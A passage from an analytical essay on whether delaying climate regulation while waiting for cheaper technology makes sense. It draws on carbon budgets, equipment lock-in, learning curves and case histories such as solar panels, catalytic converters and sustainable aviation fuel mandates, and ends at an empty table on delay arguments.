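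He described the delay as "another 10 years", but in his chart US emissions keep growing until 2030, 20 years after cuts begin on the prompt path. He also compared the fastest rate of cuts on one path with the constant rate on the other. Staying within his emissions budget would have required a constant yearly cut of roughly 2.5% starting in 2010, 4% starting in 2020 or 8% starting in 2030. His point still holds in a milder form, since ten years of delay would have raised the required yearly cut by a bit more than half, and tripling it would have taken 20 years.

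Doniger then asked the senators to imagine driving at 50 mph towards a red light. A driver who brakes early stops gently. One who brakes later can still stop but has to brake harder, and one who brakes too late ends up in the middle of the junction with his forehead through the windscreen.

The comparison is closer than he may have realised. For a car that slows down evenly,

braking force needed ∝ speed² / (2 × distance left)

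and for emissions that fall in a straight line,

yearly cut = current emissions² / (2 × budget left)

The formulas match because distance is speed added up over time, just as the carbon counted against the budget is emissions added up over time. The speed-limit analogy has no such total, so it is a poor guide to timing.

Wigley's side can fairly reply that a driver who waits may get better brakes. Doniger thought this implausible, because cutting emissions by more than 8% a year would mean installing advanced equipment at least several times faster than industry had installed ordinary equipment in recent decades. A low price doesn't guarantee that speed, since electricians still have to be trained and power lines built.

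### How much is left

The carbon budget for 1.5°C is nearly gone. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes of CO2, against emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimated 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for a 50% chance of staying within the limit. Neither figure is precise, and Forster and colleagues note that the estimate could move by around 200 billion tonnes either way, more than the whole remaining budget, depending on how much other greenhouse gases are cut.

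For higher limits, the Global Carbon Project's 2025 edition gave 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, counted from January 2026. The table subtracts this year's emissions from both figures and is based on flat emissions during a delay. Flat emissions are a reasonable guess, since total emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

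| Warming limit | Budget left, billion tonnes | Straight line to zero, starting now | Straight line to zero, after ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 7 years | budget overspent by about 280 billion tonnes |
| 1.7°C | about 480 | 22 years | 2 years |
| 2°C | about 1,010 | 47 years | 27 years |

The 20-year example is therefore close to the real situation for 2°C. Any wait would make staying below 1.5°C implausible, and a ten-year wait would do the same for 1.7°C.

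### Equipment that outlasts the delay

Wigley and his co-authors treated the long life of equipment as a reason to cut emissions slowly. That is a good reason not to close a ten-year-old power station immediately. But owners replace some equipment every year, and what they buy this year will last just as long.

Suppose all energy equipment lasts 40 years and its ages are evenly spread, so one fortieth of it wears out each year. If owners buy only clean replacements from now on, emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 40 years. The total equals 20 years of emissions at today's rate, which uses exactly the 20-year budget without anyone scrapping equipment early.

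Now suppose they buy fossil-fuelled replacements for ten more years. They then have 20 years to retire every machine, so they must retire machines twice as fast as they wear out. Even if they start with the oldest, every machine loses half of its remaining life, and the newest are scrapped 20 years early. In this example, avoiding early scrapping is a reason to start switching with the next purchase, although it was offered as a reason to wait.

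The example assumes that a clean replacement is available for everything, which is roughly true of power stations and cars but not of long-haul aircraft. It also assumes that equipment lasts 40 years. Equipment that lasts 20 years or less would wear out in time even after the delay. Lecocq and colleagues report that the cost of delay becomes negligible when equipment lasts less than about ten years.

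Long-lived things can be divided into three layers. Appliances, cars and other end-use equipment last from a few years to two decades. Buildings, transit systems and industrial plants last for several decades. The layout of cities lasts longer still, and it determines how far people travel and whether they can walk or take a train. Energy prices have little influence on many decisions about what to build or buy, so a low carbon tax may hardly affect them.

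Economists use the term lock-in for the way some choices reinforce themselves. Once a suburb depends on cars, shops move to the ring road, bus routes lose passengers, and the next family needs a car too. Lecocq and colleagues argue that two transport systems with very different emissions might cost about the same to run, but switching from one to the other later could be enormously expensive.

They also give an example of a rushed catch-up. A country that replaces a quarter of its equipment each decade promises to cut emissions by a quarter in ten years. It can make all of the new equipment emission-free, perhaps by building costly solar plants, or it can scrap another quarter early and replace both quarters with gas plants, which each cut emissions by half as much as a solar plant would. Neither option is cheap, and an earlier start would have made both unnecessary.

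In a model of a 20-year delay, the extra effort fell mainly on industry, which can change its equipment faster than transport can. If a country lets its roads and suburbs grow unchecked, its factories may therefore have to cut emissions further to compensate.

### When nobody knows the right target

A driver can see the red light. Governments don't know how much carbon dioxide is too much, and they may have to tighten or relax their target as they learn. The best-known reply to the 1996 paper deals with this problem. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, looked for the cheapest way to stay below a ceiling when change itself costs money. Leaving aside a scale factor and technical progress of 1% a year, the yearly cost in their model is

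cost = *x*² + *D*² × *A*²

Here *x* is the share of emissions the world avoids, *A* is how much that share rises in a year, and *D* is the number of years the energy system naturally takes to change. The first term is the cost of running a cleaner system, and the second is the cost of hurrying the change.

If *D* is 50 and the world raises its cuts by 2 percentage points a year, hurrying costs as much as running a completely clean system (50² × 0.02² = 1). At 4 points a year, it costs four times as much. If *D* is 20, the same two speeds cost 0.16 and 0.64 times as much as running a clean system. In most models of the time, *D* was effectively about 20. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 was more realistic, partly because new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential.

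We can also use the formula to test the ten-year delay in the example above. The delay quadruples the yearly cost of hurrying but halves the time it lasts, so the total cost doubles. With discounting at 5% a year and 1% technical progress, the total is still about 1.7 times what it would be without the delay. With a budget that tight, the savings from interest and steady progress don't cover the added cost of waiting.

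Ha-Duong and colleagues then compared CO2 ceilings that governments know in advance with one that they learn only later. In the uncertain case, the ceiling is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm.

| Ceiling | Best cut by 2020, below expected emissions | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known in advance | 19 to 24% | 25 to 72% |
| 550 ppm, known in advance | 3 to 7% | 2 to 10% |
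| Uncertain, settled in 2020 | 9 to 14% | not given |
| Uncertain, settled in 2035 | 21% | not given |

The middle rows matter most. Both have an average ceiling of 550 ppm, but uncertainty about the ceiling at least doubles the best early effort. Cutting early wastes some money if the ceiling turns out to be 650, but waiting costs much more if it turns out to be 450, because the world then has to change its whole energy system quickly. This is the insurance argument again, but here it rests on the cost of cutting emissions and doesn't need Weitzman's catastrophes.

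This result assumes that the world must stay under the ceiling at any cost, whereas a government facing huge costs might accept more warming instead. It also assumes that the strict and the lenient surprise are equally likely. Someone who thinks a lenient surprise is much more likely would cut emissions less at first.

The two papers' findings differ less than their reputations suggest. Ha-Duong and colleagues also find that the world could have waited until 2020 at little extra cost if it had known in advance that the ceiling was 550 ppm. Carbon dioxide will reach 427.7 ppm this year, according to Carbon Brief, and has lately risen by about 2.6 ppm a year. At that pace it will pass 450 ppm around 2035 and 550 ppm in the 2070s. Anyone who believes 550 ppm is safe can argue that waiting did little harm, but most of the time available for staying below 450 ppm has passed.

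### Policy that speeds up invention

So far we have assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of policy. Later economists let policy influence the rate, but even that doesn't quite settle the matter in favour of early cuts.

Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai, in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (2000), considered two ways a carbon tax could lead to better technology. If progress comes from research, the tax leads firms to do more research. This makes later emissions cuts cheaper, so the best plan is to postpone some cuts. If progress comes from learning by doing, the experience firms gain by making and installing technology, then early cuts also reduce the cost of later ones. That favours starting early, but the prospect of lower costs still favours waiting, and theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

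Goulder and Mathai's simulations supported earlier cuts under learning by doing, as did most later studies. When Schwoon and Tol added slow-changing equipment to this kind of model in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, they found that learning by doing had only a small effect on early cuts, and perhaps even a negative one. Economists also disagree about how much policy-driven invention saves overall. Sue Wing simulated a carbon tax in the US economy in *Induced Technical Change and the Cost of Climate Policy* and, unlike some others, found a large benefit from the research it prompted.

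The strongest modelling case against waiting comes from *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In the model, researchers choose between improving clean and dirty technology, and they prefer whichever is already more advanced and has the bigger market. Without intervention, they keep improving dirty technology, so its lead grows and a later switch costs more. If clean and dirty energy are good enough substitutes, a temporary policy can redirect research to clean technology. Once clean technology is ahead, market incentives keep researchers working on it without the policy.

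That model also partly supports Lomborg, because its best policy combines a carbon tax with generous research subsidies. Without the subsidies, the tax would have to be needlessly high. None of these models gives a reason not to fund research now, but their results differ on how much to cut emissions while that research continues.

### A power plant and a speed limit

Another argument for waiting does not depend on the interest rate. Some spending is sunk, meaning nobody can get the money back if the decision turns out to be wrong. Waiting keeps the choice open until more is known, and economists call the value of keeping it open option value.

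Suppose a city can build a $100 million plant to cut emissions. The plant would prevent $40 million of climate damage in its first five years and $150 million over the rest of its life. But there is a 50% chance that a much cheaper technology will make the plant obsolete after five years.

- If the city builds now, it can expect $40 million plus half of $150 million, minus the cost of $100 million. That is a gain of $15 million.
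- If it waits five years, it loses the first $40 million of benefits. It then builds only if the cheaper technology has failed to appear, for a gain of $50 million. Half of that is $25 million.

For many large projects with immature technology, building now is worthwhile but waiting is even better, which is a legitimate reason to postpone a measure.

A speed limit is different because the signs are its only upfront investment. Suppose it prevents $8 million of damage a year and costs drivers $5 million a year in lost time. If a new technology makes the limit pointless after five years, the government takes down the signs. Waiting for the technology would forgo a net gain of $3 million in each of those years and save only the cost of the signs.

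West Germany lifted the motorway speed limit it had imposed during the 1973 oil crisis, so such rules can be temporary. Opponents may still fear that a new limit would be permanent, and rules do sometimes stay in force after they are no longer needed. An expiry date or a fixed review could ease much of that worry.

Other measures fall somewhere in between. A government can change a carbon tax in the next budget, but the tax works partly by persuading companies to sink money into cleaner plants. A product standard can force a factory to retool. Turning down a thermostat or running an old coal plant for fewer hours involves almost no sunk cost.

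Option value also counts against new fossil-fuel equipment, which people who use the argument tend to forget. A company that builds a coal plant commits money it cannot recover, and a better technology could make that plant worthless just as easily as it could a solar farm. If the company waits, it can still build the plant later. Carbon dioxide is also hard to remove from the atmosphere, so a country that keeps emitting while it waits for information limits its later choices.

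### Past tonnes and future tonnes

Most of the technology that people hope for cuts emissions only once it starts running. A cheap fusion reactor in 2050 could replace the coal plants operating then, but it could not remove the carbon dioxide that coal plants emitted in 2030.

If the world starts any plan for cutting emissions ten years late but otherwise follows it unchanged, the delay adds ten years of current emissions, or about 433 billion tonnes. At Forster and colleagues' central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would warm the planet by about 0.2°C.

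Only carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, can deal with those tonnes afterwards. Solar geoengineering might mask some of the warming, but the gas would still be there. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal methods, excluding tree planting, now remove about two million tonnes a year, equal to less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. New forests remove far more, but they offset only about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. Even if the price of removal fell to $100 a tonne, removing 433 billion tonnes would cost $43 trillion.

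Removal may not fully reverse the warming either. Forster and colleagues explain that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide probably cools the planet about as much as emitting it warmed it, provided the world has exceeded its carbon budget only slightly. Some models suggest that this holds less well after a large overshoot. A plan to emit now and clean up later therefore relies on a technology that hardly exists yet, and may need more of it than a tonne-for-tonne calculation suggests.

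### When waiting is right

Waiting makes economic sense when most of the following are true.

- **The budget is large compared with the life of the equipment.** Hourcade (2010), one of the critics of the 1996 paper, accepts that the world can delay most of its cuts if it knows in advance that a fairly loose ceiling such as 550 ppm is safe.
- **The measure sinks a lot of money.** If a government can cheaply undo it, there is little to gain by holding back.
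- **Better technology or information is likely to arrive soon, and would arrive anyway.** If it depends on companies selling today's version, waiting pushes it further away.
- **Nobody fills the gap with long-lived fossil equipment.** Otherwise the later cuts begin with a bill for scrapping it.

Much of the disagreement with Lomborg comes from the size of the carbon budget. His preferred path allows 3.75°C of warming by 2100. By the same rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, and ignoring other gases, that leaves a budget of roughly 4,900 billion tonnes, or more than a century of current emissions. Ten years of delay would raise the required yearly cut by about a tenth, compared with about three-quarters for a 2°C target. Someone who accepts Lomborg's target can consistently be relaxed about delay, but the target has to be justified by estimates of climate damage, because cheap technology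 later would not be evidence that 3.75°C is safe.

The answer also depends on the measure. Wigley and his co-authors wrote when clean energy was scarce and expensive. Carbon Brief now reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. A power company can buy a clean alternative today, and a coal plant it opens next year could still be running in the 2060s. A new house without insulation may stand for a century. Airlines have a much better case for waiting, because nobody sells a long-haul airliner that runs without liquid fuel, and clean versions of that fuel are scarce and expensive. A rule that grounded the existing fleet really would resemble a 5 mph limit.

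## Does the technology arrive without the regulation?

Supporters of the technology-first position rely on publicly funded research to develop clean technology for the whole energy system, just as an airline that waits for clean fuel relies on somebody else to develop it.

### The case for research first

Lomborg's think tank, the Copenhagen Consensus Center, claims in *Climate Change* that spending 0.5% of GDP on green energy research, funded by a low, slowly rising carbon tax, would return $11 on every dollar. That share of GDP is ten times what Lomborg proposed in 2007 and would now come to more than $500 billion a year.

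The reasoning goes back to a 2009 paper for the center by two economists at McGill University. Galiana and Green, in *An Analysis of a Technology-led Climate Policy*, start from a simple identity:

emissions = economic output × emissions per dollar of output

Halving emissions in 40 years means cutting them by 1.7% a year. If output grows by 2.5% a year, emissions per dollar of output have to fall by 4.2% a year, compared with a historical rate of 1.3%. Galiana and Green thought no carbon price could close that gap with the technology of 2009. Wind and solar power needed storage that nobody could yet supply on a large scale. If governments insisted on the cuts anyway, most of the adjustment would have to come from slower growth, an approach the two economists call "brute force".

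They were right about the size of the task. Over the past decade, world output has grown by roughly 3% a year and fossil emissions by a little under 1%, so emissions per dollar of output have fallen by about 2% a year. That is faster than before, but only about half the rate they said was necessary.

They also had a good reason for wanting public money. The payoff from basic energy research may be decades away, and no government can promise companies that later governments will keep the carbon price high. So they proposed $100 billion a year of public spending and a carbon tax that starts at $5 per tonne and doubles every decade. A tax that began in 2010 would reach $80 by 2050.

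A year later, after the failed climate summit in Copenhagen, *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010) turned the idea into a political programme. Its 14 co-authors wanted clean energy to become cheaper than fossil fuels without subsidies, and a low carbon tax to pay for the work. They pointed out that American drug companies put 20% into research and American energy companies only 0.23%, because electricity from a new source sells for no more than electricity from an old one. Japanese steel and car industry associations helped to fund the meeting behind the paper, and one co-author represented the steel federation.

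Prins and colleagues thought that governments, besides funding research, should set standards and be large early customers, as they had been for jet engines and computers. Lomborg's summaries tend to leave out the standards and the purchasing.

### Where the $11 comes from

In one of Galiana and Green's results, each dollar spent on research avoids about $11 of climate damage. The research costs $3.1 trillion up to 2100, in present value at a 3% discount rate, and avoids $33.9 trillion of damage by 2200. Counting damage only up to 2110 lowers the avoided damage to $10.3 trillion, or about $3 per dollar spent.

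The success of the research is an input to this calculation. Galiana and Green used a curve that links cumulative spending to the fall in emissions per dollar, whose two parameters the user can set according to "beliefs regarding R&D success". They modelled early, middle and late success, but no case in which the research largely failed. Late success still returned $4.67 to $8.59 by 2200 at the same discount rate. They explain in a footnote that "R&D expenditures" cover every stage of innovation and deployment, not only research.

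Their comparison with brute force, which favours research by between 10 and 18 to one, has a similar problem. They assumed that strict policy would at most double the historical rate of improvement by 2050, to 2.6% a year, which they considered wildly generous. Slower growth had to supply the rest. But the dispute is about whether strict policy leads to better technology, and their comparison can't settle it because it caps that effect in advance.

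Gregory Nemet, who studies how energy technologies become cheap, reviewed the paper for the Copenhagen Consensus Center. According to the center's *Fix The Climate*, he generally agreed that a technology-led policy beats brute force by a ratio of well over one to one.

Research is still worth funding if success returns $11 for each dollar spent, even at a one-in-ten chance of success. But those odds would be a very poor reason to postpone emission cuts, so the benefit-cost ratio gives little guidance on what the rules should be in the meantime.

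### How costs fall

Engineers and economists often describe falling costs with a learning curve (also called an experience curve), which ties the cost of a product to the total amount ever made:

cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) report in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* that the learning rate for solar panels has been about 20% since the 1970s, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.32.

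Suppose the world has built one gigawatt of a new technology and the next gigawatt will cost $1 billion. With a 20% learning rate, a gigawatt costs $800 million once the total reaches two gigawatts, $640 million at four and $512 million at eight. After ten doublings, at about 1,000 gigawatts, it costs $107 million.

Suppose the fossil alternative costs $500 million per gigawatt. The new technology matches that cost once the world has built about 8.6 gigawatts, and until then somebody has to pay the difference, about $1.1 billion in total. If the learning rate is 10% instead, the world has to build 96 gigawatts first, and the difference comes to about $7.9 billion. Subsidising or mandating an immature technology can therefore be a bargain or a waste, depending on the learning rate, which nobody knows for certain beforehand.

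The formula does not include time, so a technology that nobody buys stays expensive however long the world waits. Critics of Lomborg often cite the curve for this reason. But the curve shows only a correlation, and part of it may run the other way, because people buy more of something when it becomes cheap. Steady growth also makes the cause hard to identify. If total production doubles every two years, a 20% learning rate looks exactly like a technology that gets 10.6% cheaper each year regardless of production. To find out what lowered the price, someone has to examine the product itself.

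### What made solar panels cheap

Kavlak and colleagues did this for the standard silicon panel. They wrote an equation for the cost of a watt, which in outline is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without faults)

and filled it in for three years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt, in 2015 dollars | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
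| Sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon, micrometres | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Output of a typical factory, megawatts a year | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

The researchers estimated each improvement's contribution by multiplying a representative cost for the period by the logarithm of the improvement. They couldn't alter one number at a time and add up the results, because everything changed at once. From 1980 to 2001, for example, the representative cost was about $12.30 per watt, and efficiency rose from 8% to 13%. Efficiency therefore contributed 12.30 × ln(13/8), or about $6 per watt, which is 24% of the total fall in cost.

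They then sorted the improvements by origin. More efficient cells, larger wafers and thinner silicon came mainly from research. Bigger factories brought economies of scale, and practice on the production line reduced the number of faulty panels. They divided the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. Over the whole period, research accounted for about 59% of the fall, scale for 22% and practice for 7%.

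This partly supports Lomborg. Measured in dollars, most of the fall happened before 2001, when the solar industry was tiny. But companies that sold panels did much of the research, and they had customers largely because of government policy. Germany required grid companies to buy solar power at a high fixed price, a policy called a feed-in tariff. Many American states required power companies to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources.

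Kavlak and colleagues assumed that half of the research was private, in line with its share of spending. If policies that enlarged the market prompted that private research, as well as the larger factories and the manufacturing experience, those policies account for about 60% of the fall in cost. Their share would still be around a third in the unlikely case that private research achieved nothing.

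The 60% is a rough estimate and may be too high, since some people would have bought panels for satellites and remote cabins without any policy. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46% of the fall to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8% to them over roughly the same period. Both found that practice on the production line mattered little, so "learning by doing" is a poor description of what happened. Customers mattered because they paid for research and larger factories.

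Not all economic models favour creating a market in this way. Barrett (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that the best package was a research subsidy funded by a carbon tax. In its model, subsidies for producing green energy were ineffective because they weakened the incentive to innovate. The history of solar panels is hard to reconcile with that last finding, at least for mass-produced technologies.

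Galiana and Green wrote in 2009 that subsidies to wind and solar farms were often wasteful and did not solve the key technological problems. The cost data of Kavlak and colleagues end in 2012. Since then the price of a panel has fallen by roughly another 90%, to about ten cents a watt on the world market, although American buyers pay more because of tariffs. The panels still use crystalline silicon, which no breakthrough has replaced.

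Official forecasts were also wrong. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, but it passed that figure in 2016. Technological optimists were right about solar power, though some of them had also campaigned for feed-in tariffs.

### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries are a better example for Lomborg. Sony began selling them in 1991 for video cameras, and for nearly two decades demand came from people who wanted lighter phones and laptops, without any climate rule. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2021 that the price per unit of storage had fallen by 97% since the batteries first went on sale. In a companion study with Juhyun Song, they attributed more than half of the decline they examined to research, mostly in chemistry and materials, and about 30% to economies of scale.

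Electric-car batteries came later, and governments did much more to create that market, through purchase subsidies, emission standards and sales quotas in China, Europe and California. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and averaged $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF.

A clean technology can become cheap without regulation if people want it for some other reason. Laptop owners, for example, pay for better batteries because they make laptops better. Much of what climate policy requires has no buyers of this kind, and the device that Lomborg now uses as his model had none either.

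### The catalytic converter

Lomborg is right that Los Angeles cleaned up its air without banning cars. But the engineer Eugene Houdry had developed a catalytic converter for car exhausts by the 1950s, and almost nobody used it. Lead in petrol ruined it, and a driver who bought one would have paid the whole cost while sharing the cleaner air with millions of other people. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

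In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Carmakers faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rule. The rule was technology-forcing, meaning that it set a standard no product on sale could meet. Congress based the standard on what public health seemed to need and let the companies choose which devices to use.

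The carmakers said they couldn't comply in time. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could end American car production in 1975. A vice president of General Motors said in 1972 that having to put converters on all its cars might stop production completely.

The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to give carmakers one extra year. The agency refused at first, but in February 1973 a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider. The judges reasoned that an unnecessary delay would add a modest amount of pollution, because it would affect only one year's new cars, whereas a standard that a big carmaker couldn't meet might put a great many people out of work. That April the agency granted the extra year but set interim limits, stricter in California than elsewhere, that still required large cuts.

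Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. The Environmental Protection Agency had required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, and the glass company Corning had developed a ceramic honeycomb to carry the catalyst. Because the converters cleaned the exhaust, engineers no longer had to detune engines to do so, and fuel economy improved. Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter by redesigning its engine.

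The companies' claims had some basis. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency kept granting delays, and the full cuts in unburned fuel and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. Congress also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the original limit did not become binding until the mid-1990s, nearly 20 years late. Still, the catalytic converter reached the market five years after the 1970 law, far sooner than the air bag did, and a new American car now emits about 99% less of these pollutants than a 1970 model.

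Lomborg describes the result fairly but leaves out how it came about. Research had produced the basic idea by the 1950s, and the law led carmakers to turn it into something they built and sold.

### California's electric cars

Twenty years later California tried the same thing with electric cars, and it didn't work. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold in California to be free of exhaust emissions by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003.

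Carmakers again said that the technology wasn't ready, and this time independent experts agreed. In 1995 a panel appointed by the board concluded that good enough batteries would not be available by 1998. In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 in exchange for the companies' promise to put a few thousand electric cars on the road. General Motors leased out about 1,100 EV1s, the first version of which could go about 70 to 100 miles on a charge. It later took most of them back and crushed them. After carmakers sued, the board also rewrote the 2003 requirement so that they could largely meet it with hybrids and a small number of hydrogen cars.

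The main difference was how much the technology had to improve. In 1970 a converter needed unleaded fuel and a few years of engineering. In 1990 the battery needed to become several times better and perhaps ten times cheaper, and a sales quota on seven carmakers was not going to achieve that in eight years. A legislature can rarely tell these cases apart by listening to the industry, because companies say much the same thing in both.

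The board kept a weaker version of the mandate, under which companies that sold electric cars earned credits they could sell to companies that didn't. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of about $11 million, after receiving $68 million from selling such credits that quarter. By then laptop makers had paid for much of the battery development that California had tried to force.

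### What companies promised and what they built

Governments and companies most often count on carbon capture, green hydrogen and aviation biofuel where solar panels and batteries aren't suitable. Researchers have compared some of the promises made about these technologies with what followed.

Carbon capture takes carbon dioxide out of the exhaust of a factory or power station and stores it underground. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) found that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 was never built, and that the figure for power stations was over 90%. Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt) followed 190 projects announced for 2023 and found that only 7% of the capacity was finished on time. IATA, the airlines'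 trade association, once hoped that alternative fuels would supply 10% of its members' fuel by 2017. They will supply 0.8% of the world's aviation fuel this year, according to IATA's *SAF Production Volumes Still Disappointing* (2026).

| Technology | Promise or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | about 270 million tonnes a year, if companies had built the whole first wave of plans | about 40 million tonnes a year in operation in 2022 |
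| Green hydrogen | 4.3 gigawatts of new plants in 2023 | 0.3 gigawatts on time |
| Aviation biofuel | 10% of fuel by 2017 | 0.8% in 2026 |
| Solar power | 244 gigawatts by 2030 | passed in 2016 |

The carbon capture and hydrogen percentages measure different things. A carbon capture project counts as a failure only if it is never built, but the hydrogen percentage also includes delays, which account for most of the missing plants. Of the capacity companies had announced by 2021, 86% was delayed and 14% had disappeared from the records. The pandemic, the European energy crisis and rising interest rates may also have made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad years.

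Companies have since announced even more carbon capture projects, which would have increased capacity eightfold between 2023 and 2030. If 88% of these plans fail again, the world will be capturing about 70 million tonnes of CO2 a year in 2030. Kazlou and colleagues estimate that at most 370 million tonnes is feasible, and only if plans double by 2025 and the failure rate falls to 45%, the rate for early American nuclear power. The median in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios is 900 million tonnes. Hydrogen capacity announced for 2030 nearly tripled in three years, to 422 gigawatts, but 97% of it was still at the concept or feasibility study stage. Without a carbon price, building it all would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies.

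Odenweller and Ueckerdt attribute solar power's much greater success to its modular design. Manufacturers make millions of identical panels and improve them as they go, whereas engineers have to fit each carbon capture plant to its site. Hydrogen is in between, because companies can mass-produce the core of the machine that makes it but not the plant around it.

A coal plant that captures its carbon will always cost more to run than the same plant without the equipment. Lomborg expects everyone to switch once green energy costs less than fossil fuel, which can happen with solar power but not with carbon capture. However cheap capture becomes, a plant's owner will use it only if a law requires it or somebody pays for it. The same was true of catalytic converters and of the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power station smoke. Scrubbers are technically similar to carbon capture, and they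 spread quickly in the 1980s once governments limited sulphur. Kazlou and colleagues use that growth as their most optimistic case for carbon capture.

### Aviation fuel, with and without a mandate

Airlines have the longest record of promising new technology. In *Are technology myths stalling aviation climate policy?*, Peeters, Higham and colleagues (2016) identified nine technologies that the industry had presented as answers to its emissions between 1994 and 2013. These included solar and electric aircraft, hydrogen, and fuel from algae, animal fat and jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds. They searched newspapers around the world and found 1,294 articles about them. One technology after another appeared, drew excited coverage and faded. They classed the alternative fuel with the most coverage, at 441 articles, as abandoned.

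Aircraft fuel use per passenger-kilometre has fallen by about 70% since the 1960s, but emissions rose because passengers flew nine times as far in total in 2010 as in 1970. Peeters and colleagues found a pattern of hype about new aircraft technologies, though they chose the technologies partly from their own knowledge. They suspect that the promises helped to delay regulation, but they didn't study policymakers.

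The EU and Britain now require fuel suppliers to blend in a minimum share of sustainable aviation fuel (SAF). In *Growing SAF supply*, a presentation for IATA, Idahosa and Jain (2026) put world production at 1.0 million tonnes in 2024 and 2.4 million this year. The two mandates account for about 1.3 million of this year's total, so more than half of the market exists because the law requires it.

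Mandates to use sustainable jet fuel are expensive. Ordinary jet fuel has averaged $1,257 a tonne this year and sustainable fuel $2,712, but airlines under the mandates pay around $4,000 for sustainable fuel. Burning a tonne of jet fuel emits about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If sustainable fuel cuts that by 80% over its life cycle, each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided costs roughly $575 at the market price and $1,100 under the mandates. Both figures are far above even the Biden administration's estimate of $190 for the damage a tonne causes.

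Such a price could be justified only if costs fell quickly as production grew, and there is little sign of that yet. Producers make nearly all of today's fuel from used cooking oil and other fats, and demand from airlines doesn't increase the supply of used oil. Idahosa and Jain blame the design of the mandates for the extra cost. IATA represents the companies that pay it, but the complaint is plausible. Idahosa and Jain also report that many refineries could make more jet fuel but choose to make diesel, which is more profitable. They expect 14 million tonnes of yearly capacity to operate in 2030, out of the 30 million that companies have announced.

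This is the best current example for people who fear premature mandates. A small mandate for fuels that don't depend on waste fat, with public money for the first plants, would be easier to defend.

### Cheap technology first, strict rules later

The political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues made a more political argument for putting technology first in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015). They argued that governments should begin by helping clean industries grow. Those industries then employ people, make money and lobby for stricter rules, so the companies that would lose from a carbon price face an organised opponent. They found that most countries and states with a carbon price had first adopted feed-in tariffs or renewable energy requirements. Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner developed the idea in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), adding that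 cheaper technology makes each later tightening of the rules less painful.

In 2010, two oil refiners paid for most of a campaign to suspend California's climate law until unemployment fell. Clean technology investors helped fund the opposing campaign, and about 62% of voters chose to keep the law. A state without a clean energy industry would have had fewer people willing to fund the law's defense.

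Meckling and colleagues' sequence differs from Lomborg's, although he could fairly say that both put technology before regulation. Theirs starts with policies that put equipment on roofs and in fields, the kind that Galiana and Green thought wasteful. A feed-in tariff gives more voters a stake in the technology than a research grant does, because it supports factory workers, installers and farmers with wind turbines rather than a few scientists. Their sequence also has binding rules from the start, since a feed-in tariff places a legal duty on the grid company, and it postpones only the strict carbon price.

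The coalition doesn't always win. In 2022 the US Congress passed generous tax credits for clean energy, and much of the new investment went to districts that vote Republican. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut the wind and solar credits short anyway. Industries can also defend a policy that has stopped being useful. American corn growers have protected the country's ethanol mandate for two decades, although its benefit to the climate is doubtful at best.

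## When a promise of technology becomes a postponed rule

A government that rejects a climate rule because better technology is coming may have made a sound forecast, or it may be using the forecast as an excuse to do nothing. Its speeches will sound much the same either way, so we have to judge by which rule it dropped and what it did when the technology came late.

### Twelve arguments for delay

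Delay discourse refers to arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it or acting later. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) describe twelve types and group them by the question to which each is a negative answer.

| Question | Types of argument |
|---|---|
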